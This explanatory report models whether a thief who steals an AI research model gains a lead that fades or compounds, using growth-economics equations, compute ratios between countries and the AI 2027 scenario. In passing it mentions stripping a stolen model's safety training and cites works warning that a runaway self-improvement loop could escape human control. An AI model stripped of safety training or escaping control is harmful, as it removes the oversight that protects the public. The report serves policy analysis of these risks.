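# Returns to AI software research and whether the advantage from a stolen research model fades or compounds

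## What does a thief gain by stealing a model that can do AI research?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. A large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, has billions of them, and a computer uses them to work out a reply to a user's text. They are stored in a computer file that is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the cost of training one of its mid-sized models at a few tens of millions of dollars.

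A stolen model that can do AI research is more than a valuable product, because it can also improve AI software, including the software of its own successors. The thief (the state, company or group that takes the copy and runs it) therefore gains part of the research capacity of the leader, the developer whose model it stole. The long-run value of that capacity depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster or slower. Researchers express this as the return to software research, which measures how much better AI software becomes when the total work people and machines have put into it doubles.

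### What comes with the file and what does not

A thief with the weights can run the model on their own chips, in as many copies as the chips allow, and the leader can no longer limit, monitor or shut off its use. The thief can also train the model further. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short overview that Dave Banerjee says he wrote hastily, notes that a thief could remove the safety training and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Further training can also add abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, which it had built by further training its existing general model, V3. Amodei thought this second stage was probably very cheap for a company that already had a strong model, though he expected that to change as everyone spent more on it.

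Stolen weights reveal a model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and not much else, according to Banerjee. The file does not contain the training data, the training code, or the many techniques a laboratory develops over the years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called these techniques algorithmic secrets in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and judged that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. In his view, the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, would do little for China without the training recipe. Banerjee notes that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might carry some of the secrets in its weights, and that a thief able to reach the weights has probably reached the secrets as well. A reader objected under his post that current models do not disclose the insights behind their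 own training. When a thief takes only the weights, it seems safer to assume that most of the recipe is missing.

The thief doesn't get the leader's chips either, and chips matter more for a research model than for most models, because a thief who wants thousands of AI researchers has to run thousands of copies. The leader also keeps its experienced staff and their sense of which ideas are worth testing. Because the leader continues training, the thief's model falls behind the leader's newest one unless the thief improves it or steals again.

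Aschenbrenner thought these gaps would matter very little if the stolen model could help to fill them. He worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before AI progress took off. China could then automate its own research at once, however far behind it had been, and any American lead would vanish. Banerjee gives a smaller example. If OpenAI had a future model that sped up its research fivefold, a thief could run the same model and speed up its own research by the same factor.

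The factor of five probably overstates what a thief would gain, because it would describe the model together with OpenAI's chips, code and people. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many copies of the model and test fewer of the copies' ideas.

### Software, research work and chips

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing yields, which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Amodei calls gains in this efficiency "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of two, a model that used to cost a developer $10 million costs $5 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds many small multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. In early 2025 he guessed that together they produced roughly a fourfold gain each year, compared with 1.68-fold in his team's 2020 estimate. Models also get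 cheaper to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, although prices also reflect hardware and profit margins.

Research input is the effective amount of research work done by people or AI systems. Ten cooks trying out recipes for a week provide more research input than one cook, but less than ten times as much if several try the same dish.

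AI research uses computing power in three ways. Inference compute runs a finished model, and a model doing research all day uses far more of it than a chatbot answering a simple question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher there was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiment compute tests ideas, and training compute makes the final model. Experiments can cost far more than the final training run. DeepSeek gave a figure of about $6 million for training V3, while Amodei estimated that the roughly 50,000 chips the company reportedly owned had cost on the order of $1 billion. The chips not needed for that training run go partly to developing the ideas behind it.

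A thief has to divide its chips among all three uses. While a chip is running an AI researcher, it cannot test what the researcher has proposed.

### How the loop works

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and a model that can do useful research. It runs many copies of the model, which look for better algorithms and test them. Some of the ideas work, so software efficiency rises, and the same chips can then run more copies or more capable ones. This increases research input without new hardware, and the larger research force looks for the next improvement.

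Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which staff give each new version of Claude, the company's model, code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times, while a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4. The newer model is therefore much better at making training more efficient, which is one of the things that helps produce newer models. The result needs some discounting because people fixed the goal and the score in advance, and the test code probably has far more room for improvement than the code a leading laboratory uses for its real training runs, where engineers have already made the easy improvements.

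A stolen research model can help build a better successor, which can then do the same. The main reason to expect this feedback loop to weaken is that researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Doubling the number of AI researchers will not double the discoveries if they pursue the same ideas. Experiments still need chips, and training a successor takes time. People agree that some feedback exists but disagree about its strength.

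### A higher level or a faster pace

A theft can improve the thief's software once, or it can increase the rate at which that software improves. As a hypothetical example, suppose the thief's software would have doubled in efficiency every year without the theft, and the stolen model makes it four times as efficient on the first day.

If the copy does nothing more, the thief's software keeps doubling once a year and stays four times better than it would have been, which is a permanent two-year head start. If the copy also speeds up research for a while, the thief might get one extra doubling in the first year, half a doubling in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. These extra doublings never total more than two, so the thief's software approaches 16 times what it would have been. If the thief instead gets an extra doubling every year, its advantage doubles annually without limit.

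| Years after the theft | One-time rise | Boost that fades | Lasting faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.3 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 13.5 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 14.7 | 64 |

*Thief's software efficiency, as a multiple of what it would have had without the theft.*

A year after the theft, the fading boost and the lasting one are identical. After two years, an outside observer might still not notice the difference. After ten, the multiple is about 16 for the fading boost and about 4,096 for the lasting one.

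An advantage fades if its boost to the pace of progress dies away, leaving at most a higher level of software. It compounds if it keeps raising the pace, so that the advantage grows with time. Banerjee's fivefold multiplier on research speed gives a lasting increase in pace only if improvements do not get harder to find. If they do, the thief uses up the accessible ideas five times sooner and then slows down.

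A one-time gain saves a company roughly the time and money it would have needed to make the same progress alone, and a competitor can cancel that gain by spending more or releasing something better. Banerjee doubts that a thief could earn much by selling access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs and could respond by releasing its best model. States have more at stake. Aschenbrenner believed that a lead of a few months in very advanced AI could decide a military contest, and that the leading country also needs the extra time to make the technology safe. The other side can still plan for a fixed head start, because it knows roughly how much it has to make up. If the advantage compounds, waiting makes the other side's position worse, and the date of the theft matters a great deal because an early thief has longer to build on what it took.

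Amodei raised the possibility of a compounding advantage in January 2025. Because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was writing about a lead that the United States might keep through export controls on chips, not about theft. The mechanism would work for a thief as well, but he also argued that building such systems takes millions of chips, which a thief doesn't get by copying a model. His emphasis has since changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

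### How much of the research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, "led" means that people set a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. In Anthropic's example, a data job fails overnight and an engineer gives Claude the report and asks it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the job and writes up what happened. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported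 for Reuters that AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and that Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly a matter of judgement.

Humans still chose what to work on. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside that autumn and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant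 contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

The human share of the work may keep shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The figures show that the models improved at judging what to do next, the ability they most lacked. They don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement.

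AI research was therefore not yet fully automated in late 2026, although the simplest models of the research loop assume that it is. A thief at that point would still have needed its own capable people to choose the goals and check the results. The less a stolen model depends on such people, the closer the thief comes to having the whole loop. In that loop, better software supplies more AI researchers, who then look for further improvements, though new ideas get harder to find. In the simplest models, the loop speeds up if the return to software research is above one and slows down if it is below one.

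## Why is a return of one the dividing line?

The rule comes from the economics of growth. Around 1990, several economists built models in which research drives growth, and some implied that doubling the number of researchers would double an economy's growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model that fits the record. Economists have since applied that model's central equation to single technologies such as computer chips, crops and medicines, and people who study AI now apply it to software.

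### The law of motion

Written for software, the equation is

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research input. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, so if A is 100 and rises by 50 a year, it is growing at 50% a year. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, the constant θ affects how fast software improves, while the two exponents determine whether the improvement speeds up or slows down.

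The first exponent, λ, is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the growth rate by only about 41%, because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other. The second exponent, β, is the difficulty parameter. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same research team halves each time software efficiency doubles. If β is 0.5, it falls by about 29% with each doubling.

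The return to software research, r, combines the two. Suppose research input doubles every year and software grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so the gain from extra researchers has to exactly cancel the loss from harder problems. That happens when software doubles λ/β times a year, and this ratio is r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of research input brings 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. When research input doubles every year, the total of all research done so far also doubles every year, so Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) can define the return as the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research.

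In a laboratory staffed only by people, the return measures how much software will improve with the next doubling of staff. Progress isn't self-reinforcing there, because better software doesn't add researchers.

### Software that does its own research

Now let AI systems do all the research, on a stock of chips that does not change. Research input is then the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many of them:

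E = cA

Here c depends on how many chips the owner sets aside for running AI researchers. Putting this into the law of motion gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Software efficiency now affects its own growth rate in two opposing ways. Better software supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves harder problems, which subtracts β. The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Since λ is larger than β exactly when the return, λ/β, is larger than one, the dividing line is a return of one.

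Chips appear only in c^λ, which multiplies the growth rate without changing the exponent. A thief with fewer chips therefore progresses more slowly, but the dividing line is the same.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the two researchers take three months for the second doubling, and four researchers take four and a half months for the third. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers needed triples while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. The tipping point is when the number of papers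 needed doubles each time, matching the workforce. With λ at 1, a tripling of the papers needed corresponds to a return of about 0.63, and a 1.5-fold increase corresponds to about 1.7.

The dividing line is one because E = cA assumes that each doubling of software produces one doubling of research input. This assumption is most natural when software progress simply lets the owner run more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also consider progress that makes each AI researcher more capable. They reach the same threshold by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, which they call potentially questionable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, leave the strength of that link open. In their version, progress speeds up when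 the return, multiplied by how strongly software efficiency raises research input, exceeds one. If a doubling of software efficiency were worth two doublings of research input, progress would speed up at any return above one half.

The simple equation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic. But because it assumes a fixed number of chips, it is too pessimistic for an owner who keeps buying more.

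### Foom, fizzle and the line between them

Epoch AI credits Ajeya Cotra with the terms "foom" and "fizzle". In a foom, a proportional improvement in AI software leads to a larger proportional improvement in the research that AI then produces, so progress accelerates, while in a fizzle it leads to a smaller one, so progress slows. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) adopted both terms in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety work. They judged a foom plausible, and thought it worth planning for because it would leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems.

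When the return is below one, the loop is said to "fizzle", but in this model software keeps improving, with each doubling taking longer than the last. At a return of 0.8 and λ at 1, software efficiency eventually grows with the fourth power of time, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies efficiency by about 16. Forethought gives an example with a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

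At a return of exactly one, software grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Epoch AI sets this knife-edge case aside because there is no particular reason to expect a measured return to be exactly one. Forethought suggests that politics could still keep growth steady, whatever the return. People might slow AI research down whenever progress felt too fast and loosen the restrictions when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed their rules during the COVID pandemic.

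### How long each doubling takes

The return's distance from one affects how sharply progress slows down or speeds up. When software efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last at a return of 0.8, and about 11% less time at a return of 1.2.

These factors are close to one, but they compound. At a return of 0.8, the eleventh doubling takes 5.7 times as long as the first, while at 1.2 it takes less than a third as long. Because the doubling times at 1.2 shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the whole infinite series takes about 9.2 units.

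No laboratory will get infinitely good software in that time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes the literal result, and takes the infinity to mean that something outside the model must take over before that date. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) avoids the infinity by setting a ceiling on software and lowering the return with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The equation can describe a long stretch of progress below such a ceiling and still fail near it.

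Programmes with the same return can accelerate at very different speeds, because the speed depends on λ as well. The factor for successive doublings can also be written 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), so for the same return, a smaller λ moves it closer to one. At a return of 1.2, halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the factor from 0.89 to 0.94 and increases the total time for all the doublings from about 9 units to about 18.

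Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research, and find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Their λ implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, but λ is usually taken to be at most one, as Ord does. If λ is set to 1 and their return of about 1.39 is kept, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. Progress still becomes ten times faster, but after about 23 months, which leaves half a year more to react.

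### One condition in several notations

Different writers use different letters for the same condition, and some use the same letter for different things. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the effect of existing software as A^φ in an equation for dA/dt. The law of motion above is for the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, so their φ equals 1 − β. Their threshold is φ + λ > 1 when AI researchers can readily substitute for experiment compute. Ord and Shah and colleagues use a single exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt, 1 + λ − β, which must exceed 1. Subtracting one from both sides of either condition gives λ > β.

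| Source | Quantity to compare with one | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), *Estimating Idea Production*; Epoch AI; Chan and colleagues | λ/β | the return, r |
| Whitfill and Wu | φ + λ | φ = 1 − β |
| Ord | r | Ord's r is 1 + λ − β |
| Shah and colleagues | γ | γ = 1 + λ − β |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A | 1 + λ − β when E = cA |
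| *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation | λ/φ | φ = β |

Ord's r equals the return only when the return is exactly one. With λ at 1, a return of 0.8 is 0.75 in Ord's notation and a return of 1.2 is about 1.17, so an unconverted figure from Ord understates the return. Misreading φ can cause a worse error, because *GATE* and Whitfill and Wu define it differently. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, which gives a return of 1.25 and accelerating progress. A reader who took that φ in Whitfill and Wu's sense would compute 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 and wrongly conclude that progress fizzles.

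### What a head start is worth

The previous section assumed that the three hypothetical thieves' advantages stayed level, faded or compounded. The law of motion lets us calculate how an advantage changes. The example here compares two fully automated research programmes that have the same chips and obey the same law. One has the stolen model and starts with software four times as efficient as the other's. The other shows what the thief would have had without the theft. The calculation sets λ to 1 and measures time in units of the unaided programme's first doubling. The figures that follow are calculated from the equation and don't come from a published study.

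| Time since the theft | Return of 0.8 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4 | 38 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4 | – |
| 20 | 1.4 | 4 | – |

*Software efficiency with the stolen model, as a multiple of the unaided programme's. The dashes fall after the date at which the equation sends software to infinity.*

The theft is the same in both columns, but the fourfold lead shrinks to about 1.4-fold after 20 units at a return of 0.8 and widens to about 38-fold after 5 units at a return of 1.2.

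The growth rate changes over time only with the level of software, so the programme with the stolen model passes through the same levels as the unaided one, earlier by a fixed amount of time. This head start equals the time the unaided programme initially needs to quadruple its software, which is about 2.2 units at a return of 0.8 and about 1.9 at a return of 1.2. The amount of progress that fits into that time does change. After 20 units at a return of 0.8, the unaided programme takes almost five units to double its software, so a head start of 2.2 units is worth less than half a doubling. After 5 units at a return of 1.2, the next doubling takes less than half a unit, and a head start of 1.9 units is worth more than five doublings.

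Stealing a model gives the thief a head start. A head start of two units of time matters less and less if the whole field is slowing down, and more and more if it is accelerating.

On the first day, at a return of 0.8, the software of the programme with the stolen model already grows about 29% more slowly than its rival's, because the programme has used up easy improvements that its rival still has ahead of it. At a return of 1.2, its software grows about 26% faster, because having four times as many AI researchers more than makes up for the harder problems.

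How long the lead takes to fade depends on the unit, which is the time the first doubling takes. If that is four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the thief is still 40% ahead after 20 units, or seven and a half years, and the lead takes about 85 units, or more than thirty years, to fall to 10%. If the first doubling takes a month, as in Forethought's example, the lead falls to 40% in less than two years. A return below one therefore does not guarantee that a stolen advantage will have faded by the time a government has to deal with it.

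The lead in the last column widens to 38-fold only if the return stays at 1.2 through ten doublings of the thief's software. By the fifth unit, that software has improved more than a thousandfold since the theft, and under the equation it becomes infinite a little after the seventh.

### Fading compared with what

The shrinking lead in the table depends on comparing against an unaided programme that is fully automated from the start, which represents a thief who would have had automated researchers anyway. If the thief would have got them a little later, the lead still eventually shrinks. Once both programmes are automated and follow the same growth law, one trails the other by a fixed time, and when the return is below one, the ratio between them falls back towards one.

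This comparison suits many plausible thieves because theft gives them earlier access to capabilities they would have gotten anyway. A state with a strong AI industry may be only months from automating its own research. Other actors can wait for models that anyone can download, which trail the best closed models by about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues.

The case is different if, without the stolen model, the thief would never have automated and would have kept a fixed human staff. Erdil and colleagues solve the law of motion for any given path of research input. With a constant staff, A^β rises by the same amount every year, so software still improves but its growth rate falls steadily. Cunningham and colleagues note that such a programme could accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, and that evidence from industries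 ranging from agriculture to semiconductors strongly suggests improvements get harder to find.

This comparison assumes that the stolen model does exactly as much research on the first day as the human staff would have done, with the same starting software, a return of 0.8 and λ at 1. One unit of time is now how long the automated programme takes to double its software efficiency for the first time. After 2 units, the thief's software is 1.5 times as efficient as it would have been with human researchers, and this lead is growing by 0.41 doublings per unit. After 20 units, the software is 48 times as efficient and the lead is growing by 0.17 doublings per unit. After 100 units, it is about 4,100 times as efficient and the lead is growing by 0.04 doublings per unit. These figures are also calculated from the equation.

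The boost to the growth rate fades here, as expected when the return is below one. The gap in level keeps widening, but more and more slowly, because the extra doublings become rarer while their total has no upper limit. In the previous section's example, the boost also faded, but the extra doublings never totaled more than two.

When the return is above one, it matters much less whether the stolen model is compared with an automated rival or a human staff, because its lead over both grows, and grows faster over the human staff. When the return is below one, "the advantage fades" is a complete answer only for a thief who was about to automate anyway. For a thief with no other route to automated research, the stolen model can still be worth more than everything the thief's own staff would have achieved.

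## How does the return affect the gap between thief and leader?

So far this report has compared the thief with the same thief without the stolen model. The leader and its government care more about the gap between the thief and the leader, because the leader still has the model and keeps improving it.

Suppose the thief and the leader start on the same day with the same model, fully automated research, the same return and the same λ, and differ only in chips. The compute ratio, κ, is the thief's computing power for AI research divided by the leader's. Results below without a named source are calculated from the law of motion under these assumptions and don't come from a published study.

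### How much longer the thief takes

At any level of software, the thief can run κ times as many AI researchers as the leader. Its growth rate is therefore

(dA/dt)/A = θ (κc)^λ A^(λ−β)

The thief's growth rate is the leader's growth rate at the same level of software, multiplied by κ^λ. The thief passes through the same levels as the leader but takes κ^(−λ) times as long to reach each one. With half the compute, it takes twice as long if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes only about 1.4 times as long, because the leader's extra researchers duplicate more of each other's work.

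The ratio of the thief's time to the leader's does not depend on the return. A thief with half the leader's compute and λ at 1 needs twice as long for a thousandfold improvement, whether the return is 0.5 or 1.5. The return does affect how long the leader takes, and therefore how many extra months the thief needs.

### The gap in capability

If the return is below one, the leader's software eventually grows as a fixed power of time, t^(1/(β−λ)). At any moment the thief has the software that the leader had at κ^λ times the present time, so the ratio of the thief's software to the leader's approaches κ^(λ/(β−λ)), which equals

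κ^(r/(1−r))

A thief with half the leader's compute ends up with half the leader's software efficiency if the return is 0.5, and a sixteenth if the return is 0.8.

The large difference arises because better software speeds up further software research. A leader with twice the thief's chips has one extra doubling of research input, which at a return of 0.8 brings 0.8 of an extra software doubling. That better software supplies more AI researchers, who bring a further 0.64 of a doubling, then 0.512, and so on. The total is four doublings, or a factor of 16. At a return of 0.5, the total is one doubling. At a return of one or more, the successive gains don't shrink, so the total has no limit.

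| Time since the theft | Return of 0.5 | Return of 0.8 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 32 | – |
| 20 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 1,024 | – |
| Long run | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

*Leader's software efficiency as a multiple of the thief's, when the thief has half the compute and λ is 1. One unit of time is the leader's first doubling. The dashes fall after the date at which the equation sends the leader's software to infinity.*

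The thief's software improves in every column. At a return of one, it doubles every two units of time, while the leader's doubles every unit. At a return of 0.8, the gap takes a long time to reach its long-run figure, and after 100 units the leader is about 13 times ahead.

When the return is below one, the long-run ratio between thief and leader, κ^(r/(1−r)), depends on their chips and not on the quality of the stolen model. A thief that had automated its research with a weaker model of its own would approach the same ratio. When the return is above one, the head start from the stolen copy keeps gaining value, but so does the leader's larger stock of chips. The thief can therefore be much better off than it would have been without the theft and still fall further behind the leader every month.

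The formulas also apply when the thief has more compute than the victim. A state that steals from a small company and has twice the company's compute would end up 16 times ahead of it at a return of 0.8.

### Months and multiples

People usually describe a lead in AI in months, but the delay in months and the gap in capability can grow differently. With half the compute and λ at 1, the thief's delay in reaching any level equals the time the leader took to reach it. At a return of 0.8, the leader needs about 24 units of time for a thousandfold improvement, so the thief arrives about 24 units later. The delay grows without limit at higher levels, although the leader's software is never more than 16 times as efficient as the thief's. At a return of 1.2, the same improvement takes the leader only 6.3 units, so the thief is 6.3 units late. The delay cannot exceed about 9.2 units, the total time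 the leader needs for all its doublings, but the gap in capability widens without limit.

It matters that the thief's delay behind the leader is bounded, because real software must have some ceiling. If the return stays above one until shortly before that ceiling, the thief reaches it a limited time after the leader. The capability gap is enormous for a while and then closes. The outcome depends on what the leader can do with its better AI during those months, which is largely a military and political matter.

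### Theft as an equaliser, and the fast loop as a monopoly

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country racing to build very advanced AI may not gain the decisive strategic advantage it hopes for, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They think this advantage may require a large lead, not just the best model. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's weights, they argue, but would also need to be skilled at using and improving the model.

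The gap also depends on the compute ratio. A single theft gives the two sides equal software on the first day, but they stay roughly equal only if the thief has about as much compute or the return is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a decisive advantage requires software 100 times as efficient as the rival's. A thief with half the leader's compute never falls that far behind if the return is below about 0.87. For a thief with a seventh of the leader's compute, the return must be below about 0.70. At a return of one or more, even a thief with 90% of the leader's compute eventually falls that far behind, unless both reach a ceiling first or the thief steals again.

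Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that a self-accelerating loop would open a large gap. They reply that such a loop also makes people more likely to lose control of their AI systems, in which case no government holds the advantage. This reply gives a reason to doubt that the leader would benefit from winning, but no reason to expect a smaller gap between the thief and the leader.

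*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on the loop. It warns that fully autonomous AI research could give one state a "strategic monopoly", or complete dominance over its rivals, and that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely, even if progress is not explosive. A head start over a rival with the same compute can last for years at a return below one, but it lasts indefinitely only at a return of one or more. A leader with more chips keeps a permanent advantage at any return, but below one that advantage comes from its chips, not from having moved first.

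They do not expect rivals to wait for this to happen. Their paper is mainly about states sabotaging each other's AI projects to prevent a monopoly. They also think a state running the loop at full speed would probably lose control of it.

In a third case, the thief steals one model and the leader then tightens security enough to prevent another theft. The leader has the better chips, but it has lost time that it could have spent on safety. Suppose the leader needs six months to get from the stolen model to a much more dangerous one, and the thief has a quarter of its compute. With λ at 1, the thief needs 24 months, which leaves the leader 18 months to spare. With λ at 0.5, the thief needs 12 months, which leaves six. If the thief would otherwise have taken a year to build an equivalent of the stolen model, the theft takes away 12 months of the leader's spare time in both examples, which is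 two-thirds of the total when λ is 0.5.

This subtraction works at any return. But such a large improvement is plausible in six months only if the loop is fast, which generally means a return near or above one, or a very fast start. At a return well below one, both sides might need many years, and losing one year would matter less.

Theft could arguably calm a race, because a rival holding the leader's model no longer has to guess how good it is. This argument seems most convincing when progress is slow. When the return is above one, the thief's knowledge of the leader's capabilities goes out of date faster and faster.

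### China's compute against America's

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute built since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If a Chinese thief and an American leader each pooled all their country's chips for AI research, κ would be about 0.14.

The estimate relies on customs records, which may miss smuggled chips. In a separate report from April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total. If the 10% estimate excludes all of them, China's share rises to about 15% and κ to about 0.21.

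A country's chips are usually spread among many companies and uses, though, so no single research programme has all of them. *Why America Wins*, an essay explaining a scenario discussed below, makes this point about the United States and China. The essay supposes that China concentrates 10% of the world's compute in one national project while the leading American project has only 15–20%, which puts κ between 0.5 and about 0.67. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that China would have about 12% of the world's compute in late 2027, against the same 15–20% for the leading company. If China pooled all of its compute, κ would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

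| Comparison | κ | Thief's time to reach any level, as a multiple of the leader's | Leader's long-run lead at a return of 0.5 | Leader's long-run lead at a return of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of China against all of the US | 0.14 | 7.2 | 7.2 | about 2,700 |
| The same, adding smuggled chips | 0.21 | 4.8 | 4.8 | about 530 |
| Pooled Chinese project against a US project with 20% of world compute | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
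| Dean's 12% against a US project with 15% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

*Calculated from the formulas above, with λ at 1 for the times. The long-run leads do not depend on λ.*

At a return of 0.8, the long-run lead ranges from 2.4-fold to about 2,700-fold, depending on whether the comparison is between projects or countries. How much each government centralises its chips may therefore matter as much as the return does. The range is much narrower at a return of 0.5.

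The formulas hold κ constant, but it may change. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If a thief's share falls while the loop is running, the gap becomes wider than the table shows. More smuggling or looser export controls would narrow the gap.

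### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), China steals a research model called Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, the leading American company. DeepCent, the company at the centre of China's national effort, then uses the stolen model to speed up its own research.

By August, China has 10% of the world's compute, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent has adapted the stolen model but works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. The equation gives the same pace when κ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Six months after the theft, it would put DeepCent where OpenBrain was after three months, a lag of three months. In the scenario the lag is two months. The equation leaves out the help DeepCent gets from a spy, who keeps passing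 it algorithmic secrets until the summer.

The lag then changes little, but each month of it represents more progress. OpenBrain works at 3 times its unaided human pace in January, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. Two months of work therefore equals about half a year of ordinary algorithmic progress at the January pace, about four years at the August pace and about eight at the September pace. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, where neither side slows down, DeepCent is three months behind by late 2027 and China is desperate for a mutual slowdown.

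The scenario doesn't give a value for the return to software research. OpenBrain's acceleration fits a return above one, but it would also fit a lower return while AI takes over a growing share of the work from people. The scenario does show that a thief could run a stolen research model well, keep the lag to a few months and still be losing.

### Repeated theft and a leader that slows down

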